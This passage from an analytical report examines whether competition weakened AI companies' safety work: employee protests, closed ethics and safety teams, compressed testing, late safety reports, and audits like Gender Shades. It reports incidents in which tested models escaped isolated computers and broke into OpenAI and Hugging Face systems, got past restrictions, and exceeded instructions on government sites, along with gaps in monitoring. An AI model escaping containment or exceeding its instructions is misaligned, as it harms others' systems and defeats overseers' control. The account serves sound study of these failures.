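Together these studies are good evidence that many companies rewarded speed and revenue and left fairness to a few determined individuals. The evidence about competition is much weaker, because most interviewees talked about revenue, deadlines and bad publicity, which would matter to a monopolist too. None of the studies compared companies with many rivals to companies with few. The studies also found participants through personal contacts, and two share authors at Microsoft Research, so their samples may overlap.

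### Project Maven and the power to leave

Competition can also give employees more bargaining power, because losing skilled staff to a rival hurts a company that is already short of them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers had a lot of power and that the best thing they could do was "vote with their feet".

The best-known test was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts interpret drone footage. Google won a contract for it in September 2017 and tried to hide its role behind another contractor. After the press revealed the contract in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and a dozen resigned, as Castelino (2018) reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*. The signers rejected the usual competitive argument, writing that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't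 make this any less risky for Google" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018).

In June, under pressure from employees, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. It was giving up work that it had expected to grow from $9 million to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018). But Google didn't promise to refuse other military AI contracts, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including the data company Palantir, so the employees may have had little effect on what the military got.

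In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020), a researcher at CSER, tried to explain why such protests worked. The paper is an example of someone from the existential safety community studying the employees whom the race models leave out. Belfield attributed the protests' success to bargaining power, which depends on how much each side would lose without an agreement. Google would lose a lot if its specialists left, because replacements were scarce and products needed constant maintenance, while the specialists could quickly find another well-paid job. Google was also more exposed to public opinion than a company like Palantir, which relies on a few large clients.

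Belfield also applied a theory about veto players, parties who must all agree before anything can change. Google's managers and the Pentagon seem to have thought that only they needed to agree, and then discovered that employees had to as well.

He didn't assume this would last. Universities were training many more specialists, which would weaken each one's position unless demand grew as fast. A larger workforce might share fewer values. Few technology workers belonged to a union, and confidentiality agreements kept many of them quiet even after they left. He also quoted two Google employees who had organised against Dragonfly, the company's plan for a censored search engine in China. They called relying only on protests against one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

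Some organisers said they were punished for their activism. Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, helped lead the November 2018 walkout, in which 20,000 Google workers protested against the company's handling of sexual misconduct. She said that Google later told her to give up her work at AI Now, and she left Google in July 2019. Google denied retaliating.

### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the work on datasheets and model cards, co-led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices in their training data and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. In December Google replied that it accepted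 her resignation, but she said it had fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the paper ignored research that had reduced some of these problems. Almost 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised, but Gebru didn't return. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying she had broken its security rules.

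Critics of ethics washing thought this confirmed that a company would employ ethics researchers only until they criticised something it valued. That seems right but incomplete. Google had commercial reasons to dislike the paper, because it already used language models in its search engine and OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3 six months earlier. But no public evidence shows that a rival affected the decision. The dispute was also about Google's internal review of research and the way managers treated Gebru, a Black woman who had just criticised the company's record on diversity.

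The episode also showed a limit to Belfield's argument. Gebru was famous, other employers wanted her, and she was hard to replace as a critic, but Google could build language models without her.

### What safety writers expected of staff and boards

Apart from Belfield, existential safety writers paid more attention to who controls a company than to how it promotes its staff. OpenAI was their main practical experiment. When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in and left a nonprofit board in control, so that the board could in principle put safety before profit. This addressed the investor pressure that Metcalf and colleagues described the same year, but not the pressure from bonuses and launch targets lower in the company.

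In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Employees had the power Belfield described, and they used it to defeat the board that was supposed to restrain the company. Many were loyal to Altman, and many stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale. A later outside review found that concern about product safety hadn't caused the dismissal, so the dispute wasn't simply between safety and profit. The episode showed that a board can't easily overrule staff who have jobs available elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the limit on investors' returns as part of a restructuring, though its nonprofit kept formal control.

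### Which teams the companies closed

In November 2022 Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, dismissed about half its staff, including almost all of the team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, led that team. Musk had loaded the company with debt and wanted to cut costs everywhere, so competition is a poor explanation for the dismissals.

Microsoft is a much better example of competitive pressure. It cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people in 2020 to seven in October 2022, and dismissed the rest in March 2023. The technology newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of an October 2022 meeting in which an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". A team member asked him to reconsider, and he refused because the pressure would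 remain. The executive didn't name a rival. Four months later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that it had made Google dance.

Meta closed its responsible innovation team in September 2022. In November 2023 it broke up a separate responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI products. Companies often defend such moves by saying that responsibility belongs in every product team. Many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed wanted that, but they also wanted required reviews before each release and somebody accountable for them. Without these, an employee who moves to a product team has the same launch targets as everyone else there.

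OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on a concern of existential safety researchers. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Several people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received its 20%. Leike had a grievance, but their account supports his. It also fits what Madaio's participants said about teams dropping work that wasn't part of an official process, although OpenAI had publicly promised resources for this work.

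OpenAI later closed two more groups. The group that advised on the company's readiness for very powerful AI closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. A small team responsible for explaining and upholding the company's mission closed in February 2026.

The number of safety staff grew elsewhere. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI from 350 to over 400 in 2023, the year it closed its ethics and society team. Google DeepMind's team for the safety of very advanced AI said it grew by 39% in 2023 and another 37% by August 2024. Leike went to Anthropic, where he led similar research. Competition had given him another place to work, but OpenAI lost a senior critic when he left.

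However, staff numbers are a poor measure of influence. A safety team can double while the company around it triples. Companies also count differently, and Microsoft's 400 included people who had other duties. A count also doesn't show whether anyone on the team can stop a launch. The first recommendation from a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues was that someone on the team should have that power.

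The ethics community was partly right that competition would weaken safety work from inside companies. The Microsoft recording is close to direct evidence of this, and for OpenAI the link to rivals is a reasonable inference. But several large developers hired more safety staff in the same years under the same competition. OpenAI and Anthropic also hired safety researchers years before they had much revenue, because their founders considered safety part of the company's purpose. This fits badly with a finding in *Owning Ethics*, where Metcalf and colleagues reported that companies might turn to ethics only once they were confident of surviving.

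### Google's staff try again

In April 2026 Google employees tried to stop the company from letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. Their protest was much like the one in 2018, but this time they failed. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai in a letter to refuse. They argued that Google couldn't monitor what its models did on such networks and would have to trust the military, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google signed the day the letter came out, a person familiar with the deal said in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

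According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to let the military use their models for "any lawful purpose" when Google accepted the same terms. Anthropic had asked for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk. A company that refused such terms could therefore expect to lose the business to a rival and perhaps be punished as well.

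The protest also involved a much smaller share of employees. Nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company signed in 2018, compared with about 0.3% of roughly 190,000 in 2026. Employees also had more reason to fear losing their jobs, because Google had laid off about 12,000 people in 2023 and fired around 50 in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

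In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the researcher Alex Turner reasoned that Pichai was unlikely to respond to a speech about ethics but might listen if even a few employees who were hard to replace were ready to leave. Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, might be enough on his own. Turner first had this idea about Google's immigration enforcement contracts, and later tried to stop the Pentagon deal. Dean signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic but, by Turner's account, didn't firmly oppose Google's own contract.

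Other employees turned to collective action. British DeepMind staff sought union recognition, and their wider campaign proposed "research strikes" in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini (Fortune, May 2026). Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). A Google director left in June over the military contracts (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, also resigned. She told colleagues in a letter that racing to deploy AI agents in the present political situation was "a terrible idea" (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

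Belfield's doubts about the future of activism look well founded. Leading researchers were still scarce in 2025, when companies were offering them far more than in 2018, in some cases over $100 million. But scarcity alone wasn't enough to make activism succeed. Those researchers could have seriously harmed Google by threatening to leave together, but too few made the threat.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

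Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company raised about $81 billion and ended the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Its staff had already felt commercial pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team there, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

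Anthropic's shares now trade daily, so anyone can see how a delayed model affects their price, and investors who dislike the delay can move their money to Alphabet or Microsoft within minutes. This makes AI Now's 2018 argument about shareholders easier to test. Many employees also own shares, so the people who would have to argue for caution lose money when the price falls.

Some effects may counter this pressure. With $81 billion in hand, Anthropic depends less on pleasing the next private investor. Employees who can sell their shares can afford to resign. Securities law requires the company to tell investors about serious risks, and in its amended filing of 10 November Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

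Anthropic also has some legal protection as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. In a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, but in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, 2% would have cost about $35 billion, so the listing makes it far easier for investors who care about safety to sue. However, courts have hardly tested the duty, and it leaves directors a lot of discretion.

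In 2023 Anthropic also set up a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that would gain the power to choose most of the board. The company said at the time that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's experience suggests that such a board is hardest to rely on when employees and investors both oppose what it wants.

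Researchers cannot yet test whether the listing weakens Anthropic's precautions. The most useful evidence would be a costly delay for safety reasons, a fall in the share price, and internal records of how managers handled the next model.

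## Releasing systems before they are adequately tested

Both AI ethics and existential safety researchers expected rivalry to make companies release AI systems too early. They agreed more closely on this than on anything else about competition, but ethics researchers were thinking of repeated harm to particular people, while existential safety researchers were thinking of a single, irreversible failure.

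### Experiments on the public

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman in the suburbs of Phoenix. Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking, and the employee meant to watch the road was distracted. Whittaker and colleagues treated the crash as part of an experiment on people who had never consented to it. They thought Uber and its rival Waymo had good reason to choose Phoenix, since Arizona allowed driverless cars and had no plan in case something went wrong.

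They also described Watson for Oncology, IBM software that recommended cancer treatments and was on trial in hospitals around the world. Reporters had obtained internal documents about "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. Pearson, an education company, had inserted motivational messages into its learning software to see how 9,000 students would respond, without telling the students, their parents or their teachers.

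Whittaker and colleagues blamed weak penalties for failure and companies that put profits and market dominance ahead of safety. Uber had suffered no serious consequences by the end of 2018, and prosecutors later charged the employee but not the company. Whittaker and colleagues predicted that without strong regulation, such experiments would "only expand in size and scale".

The three cases don't all support this explanation equally well, and only Uber's has much evidence of rivalry. That evidence came from a separate trade secrets trial a month before the crash, where Waymo's lawyers produced messages in which the engineer who had run Uber's self-driving programme called the work a race and wanted to take every shortcut. But he had left Uber ten months before the crash, and Uber said it had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking to prevent erratic driving. The best-known of Watson's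 unsafe recommendations was for an invented patient, so it harmed nobody. The problem with Pearson's messages was a lack of consent, which the students had a right to give or refuse, rather than a lack of testing, and a longer test would only have involved more students.

### A failure nobody could learn from

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that humanity can't manage existential risks by trial and error, because it wouldn't survive the first error. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues also allows only one launch.

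Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 uses. Testers who try it 1,000 times have about a one in ten chance of seeing the problem. If a million people each use it once on the day it comes out, it will go wrong about 100 times. When each failure is small and the company can repair the damage, it can defend an early release as a quick way to find the flaw. Ethics researchers objected that users suffer the harm, and that a flaw affecting a small group may never show up in the averages. The defence also fails when a single failure could be catastrophic.

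In both cases, a longer test can rule out lower failure rates. Testers who run n independent trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. At 1,000 trials a week, a week without a failure rules out rates above about 0.3%, and six months without one rules out rates above about 0.012%. Even the longer test works only if the trials resemble real use, because a test of any length will miss a fault that appears only in conditions nobody tried.

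OpenAI has increasingly favoured learning about its models by releasing them. In March 2025 it said its caution over GPT-2 reflected an older view that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. It now expected a series of smaller steps that it could learn from. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of "rewriting history". He thought the new account favoured releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Testers would find it hard to get such evidence before a release, especially if they had only a week.

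### ChatGPT and the launches of early 2023

Google announced a chatbot model, LaMDA, in 2021 but hadn't offered it to the general public when ChatGPT came out. At a staff meeting in December 2022, its managers said that a company of Google's size had more to lose than a start-up from a chatbot that invented answers.

Google and Meta did not stay cautious for long. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, summoned four employees on a Friday shortly before Christmas, disrupting their weekend, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). In January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Google's management had issued a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms. An internal presentation included a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept. At Meta, employees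 circulated memos asking for faster approval of AI products.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot the next day. The speed of Microsoft's launch surprised Google (Mollman, 2023). One of Google's promotional images showed Bard giving a wrong answer. At an event in Paris on 8 February, a Google executive couldn't demonstrate another AI feature because she couldn't find the phone it was running on (Fast Company Middle East). Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

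Those were mistakes in publicity, and Bard itself didn't open to the public until 21 March. More seriously, two employees whose job was to review AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made false and dangerous statements. Google replied that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of such concerns.

Bing's chatbot insulted some of its first users and told a journalist to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. Before the launch, in November 2022, a user in India had complained on Microsoft's support site about a rude test version. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later said that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. ChatGPT can't have caused the Indian tests, which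 began before it came out, but Microsoft had wanted to take customers from Google for years.

By March 2023, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about things the company could fix later. He added that the first company to introduce a product usually wins in the long run, sometimes by a matter of weeks. Whether or not chatbots offered a large first-mover advantage, a senior manager believed they did and concluded, as the race models predict, that Microsoft should put speed ahead of problems it could fix later.

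Other accounts from inside the companies are less informative. The Decoder reported that a Google employee had told Bloomberg of an "unhealthy combination of abnormally high expectations and great insecurity". This is evidence of the mood at Google, but not that Google dropped any test. The green lane is better evidence because managers changed a review process in response to a rival's launch, within weeks of it. The shared expectation therefore held for Google in early 2023.

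AI Now's forecast of larger experiments was also correct. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview", and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, compared with the 9,000 students in Pearson's experiment. But people knew they were using ChatGPT and, unlike Pearson's students, could stop.

### From six months of testing to a few days

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. An early version had been ready since August 2022, so OpenAI was holding back a better model than ChatGPT throughout Google's code red.

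OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. One person involved said they had basically failed at the process. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

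The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups only days to test new models. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one tester called this "reckless", and the time was sometimes less than a week. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. They were well placed to know how much time testers had but less so to know why, so the link to competition from Google, Meta and xAI is more of an inference.

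OpenAI answered that it had automated many of its tests. This is a reasonable defence up to a point, because software might run as many trials in a week as people used to run in six months. But someone still has to think of the right trials. METR, which had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model that spring, complained of the short time and said it could test the model only in simple set-ups. A small update needs less testing than a model as new as GPT-4 was, so the two testing periods aren't strictly comparable.

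Later that month OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, sometimes by praising dangerous decisions. It withdrew the update within days. Some of its expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial had liked it. OpenAI did not mention competitors in its explanation, and a monopoly could easily have made the same mistake if it judged its products by how much people enjoyed them.

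In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because of Google's Gemini, three years after ChatGPT had prompted one at Google (Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later. The timing suggests competitive pressure, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI skipped a safety test to meet the release date.

### Reports that came late

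Developers usually publish a safety report, called a model card or system card, for each new model. In 2025 several of these reports appeared weeks after people had begun using the models, and one model never got a report.

| Model | Release in 2025 | First safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
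| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | none | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

A company that publishes its report late may still have tested its model. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and regarded the first release as experimental. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need a report. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before publishing anything about it. But outsiders had to take such assurances on trust for three to six weeks, when they most needed to know what could go wrong.

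Competition could plausibly explain why these companies launched systems before finishing the reports on them, but none of them gave it as the reason. A few people can write such a report in a few weeks, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could have started earlier. The reports may have been late because some managers cared little about them, rather than because of pressure from rivals.

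### Models that companies held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and decided not to release it, partly because it didn't want to set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November because, according to press reports, its executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first. OpenAI had no way of knowing how long Anthropic would wait, so Anthropic's restraint could hardly reassure it. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first without preventing the race.

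Companies continued to delay or restrict some releases. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for more safety tests, pointing out that the company couldn't take the weights back once people had downloaded them. OpenAI released the model a few weeks later. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first.

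A limited release can also make commercial sense, since it reserves scarce computing power for customers who pay well. But it gives up some sales, and according to the simplest version of the race argument, companies won't give up sales while rivals are close behind. Across the industry, the prediction that companies would release systems too early was partly right. The same companies rushed some models and held back others, and they seem to have been most careful when they could name a specific danger, such as hacking.

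### When the test itself was the danger

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on computers it believed were isolated. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI had never planned to release. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests that year. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that they didn't break out, because Anthropic had connected them to the internet by mistake.

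Both communities had worried mainly that companies would test too little before a release. In this case the harm came from the testing, and delaying the model's release would have prevented none of it. Critch and Krueger probably came closest to anticipating this kind of failure when they warned that a hurried team might not notice how powerful its system was, or might fail to secure it.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed that models were reaching the internet when they shouldn't. On 27 June, an alert led staff to more of the same activity, but they decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). On 5 July, an outage led to a security investigation. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests, and the attack followed within a week.

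In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI blamed the incident partly on the models' training and partly on its own safeguards. It had tested the models without the protections used in its public products because it wanted to measure what they could do without them. Its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning weren't running on these tests either. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it had installed by August would have given its security team more than a day's notice before the break-in. It also admitted that the managers who handled the July outage hadn't known how much the models were communicating with each other.

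The account seems to describe an organisation in which one team didn't know what another had seen. None of this shows that a competitor made OpenAI carry on, but haste could leave teams equally uninformed, since people under pressure have less time to pass on a warning or ask why a system has failed. Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI put at about 20% of what the monitored models use. With the same fixed supply of computers, a developer that monitors everything gets about a sixth less work out of its models than a rival that monitors nothing.

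The outside investigation couldn't settle the question. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers, who had six days and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The investigators studied what the models did and why, but nobody independent has published a similar study of the managers who let the tests continue.

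One of the three, METR's Ajeya Cotra, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Her comment returns to the older worry about final failures, though people could learn from this failure, and OpenAI changed a good deal as a result. It is not yet possible to test whether a later failure will be irreversible.

### OpenAI's pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its research models from running code or using the internet. On 7 August, it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy it had updated in April 2025, requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company does not intend to release it.

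On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

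Anthropic had said four days earlier that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to pause. This meant OpenAI slowed down without any public promise that its closest rival would do the same. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, the others do too. Two weeks is far too short to test that, and Axios observed that neither company was actually stopping.

The second pause followed a failure on 20 September, when a model in training got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later all training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. It had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that its monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to the statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest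 models after agents probed US government sites* that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The wider pause lasted until 1 October, by the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and since then OpenAI has barred live internet access during the training of its frontier models.

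OpenAI had spent weeks and a great deal of money on containing its models just before the September failure, so it is hard to blame the failure on a lack of effort. The company still relied on a false assumption. More time might have revealed the mistake, but only if somebody had thought to check that assumption.

The pauses are evidence against the claim that no developer will slow down alone, but weaker evidence that OpenAI freely chose caution. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, California would soon sue it over the break-in, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Competition for staff may therefore have pushed OpenAI towards safety while competition for customers pushed it the other way.

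### Telling competition from haste and ignorance

Organisations without rivals also use systems they haven't tested. Los Angeles County adopted software in 2013 to predict which children were in danger. According to Whittaker and colleagues, the county didn't check how well the software worked until after the death of a child whom the software had failed to identify. A county has no competitor in child protection, but it has a tight budget and busy staff. AI companies can be short of time and expertise too, so releasing a poorly tested system isn't in itself evidence of a race.

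Records of what people knew beforehand can help rule out ignorance. Google's reviewers had objected to Bard before it opened to the public, so managers knew about the risks when they decided to release it. At OpenAI in July 2026, the people who restarted the tests apparently didn't know what others had noticed in May. To show that competition was responsible, and not just impatience, the records must also link the decision to a rival. Schillace's email and Google's green lane provide that link, but most of the evidence about OpenAI's testing times does not.

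Launches that fall close together are weak evidence that companies are reacting to each other, because this would often happen by chance. Suppose a company has four main rivals and each announces something important every two months, or 24 announcements a year in total. If the dates are random, any launch has about a 63% chance of falling within a week of at least one of them. GPT-4o's release a day before Google's conference is more suggestive, because Google had announced the conference date months earlier. Better evidence would come from comparing how long the same company tested its models when it expected a rival's launch and when it didn't. The companies have these figures but don't publish them.

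A minimum testing requirement for every developer would be another way to tell whether competition or ignorance causes inadequate testing. If companies cut their tests because they are afraid of falling behind, the requirement should lead to longer tests without much resistance, since no company would fall behind by complying. If the cause is ignorance, companies might test for longer and still miss the same faults. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety report no later than the release of a new frontier model, and OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices fit that law and the European rules. But the California law sets no minimum length for the tests, so a company can comply by publishing a report on a very short test, as long as it meets the deadline.

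## Reputation, liability and public audits as pressure toward safety

A law that makes developers publish safety reports, as California's does, protects people only if somebody reads the reports and acts on them. Customers might switch to a safer product, victims might sue, or a regulator might intervene. In most industries, these reactions are a large part of why companies take care. Competition strengthens the pressure from customers, because they can only switch if another company offers an alternative.

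### Why safety usually pays

Askell and colleagues pointed out that a price war is a collective action problem too. Sellers would all earn more if they kept prices high, but each has a reason to undercut the others, which benefits customers. Competition over safety could work the same way. If buyers can tell which products are dangerous, they pay less for them or avoid them, and the maker's reputation suffers. Liability law makes a company pay when its product injures someone, and regulation is meant to correct market failures.

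AI companies have the same incentives, but Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were weaker than in other industries. Someone who buys a complex model can't judge how safe it is, any more than an airline passenger can judge the software that flies the plane. Waiting to see what goes wrong is risky if the first failure may be irreversible. The company may not know how safe its model is either, because neural networks are hard to interpret. An overconfident developer could therefore spend too little on safety even without a rival.

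Many of the harms also fall on people who didn't buy the product. When Volkswagen recalled about 8,000 cars in 2018 because of a possible brake fault, pedestrians had as much reason to worry as drivers. Software that scores criminal defendants is a more extreme case, because courts buy it and defendants bear most of the harm.

Liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million (a 1% chance of losing everything it owns). It would therefore refuse to spend $500 million on removing the risk, although the benefit to society would be 20 times the cost.

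Regulators could require the precaution, but unless they understood the technology in detail, their rules might be too strict or too lax. Companies can also move abroad, so countries may compete for them by loosening their rules. If AI progress came in a sudden leap, customers and courts would react too late to matter.

### The comparison with drugs

Drug companies also gain a lot from being early, and trials take years, but they generally don't compete by skipping them. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that older industries have to bear more of the cost of their failures. Regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers together raise the "bottom", so a race to the bottom stops at a level of safety most people accept.

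They didn't test this explanation against the history of the drug industry, but it fits fairly well. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The company hadn't tested whether the medicine was safe, and no law required it to. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Companies continued to race, but every competitor had to do the safety work.

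This history also suggests that reputation and lawsuits alone weren't enough, and that regulation probably contributed most to safety. That is discouraging for AI. A drug regulator can demand a randomised trial, which is a well-understood way to find out what a drug does, but nobody has an equally good test of whether a language model is safe.

### Gender Shades

If buyers can't judge a product, an independent tester might do it for them and publish the result. Ethics researchers tried this with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an algorithmic audit of commercial software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++.

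The usual test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned people (80% in one and 86% in another), so a product could do badly on darker-skinned people and still get a good score. Buolamwini and Gebru instead used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist confirmed each person's skin type.

The products were right 88% to 94% of the time overall, but darker-skinned women, who appeared in 21% of the photographs, accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Poor photographs from the African parliaments didn't fully explain the disparity. Among the South African members, whose pictures were of comparable quality, Microsoft's only errors were on darker-skinned women.

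The auditors sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products that August, along with two from companies the first audit hadn't named, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error, darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error, lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
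|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

The companies' overall error rates also fell, by 6 to 8 percentage points, so they didn't have to trade accuracy for fairness. In Elzayn and Fish's model of unequal service, competition closes the gap between groups only if customers notice small differences in quality, and an audit makes such differences much easier to notice.

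### How much did naming the companies achieve?

The auditors named several rivals together, hoping that if one fixed its product, competition would push the others to follow. Microsoft and Megvii released their new versions a day apart, about six months after receiving the results. This is the response the auditors hoped for, but the close timing could easily be a coincidence.

The larger difficulty is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we don't know how much they improved without being named. At the three named companies, the average error for darker-skinned women fell by 22.5 points, from 30.0% to 7.5%. If the audit had made no difference, Amazon and Kairos would have improved by about the same amount. They averaged 26.9% in 2018, so they would have started at about 49%, hardly better than guessing. That seems unlikely, so general progress in the industry probably doesn't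 explain the whole difference.

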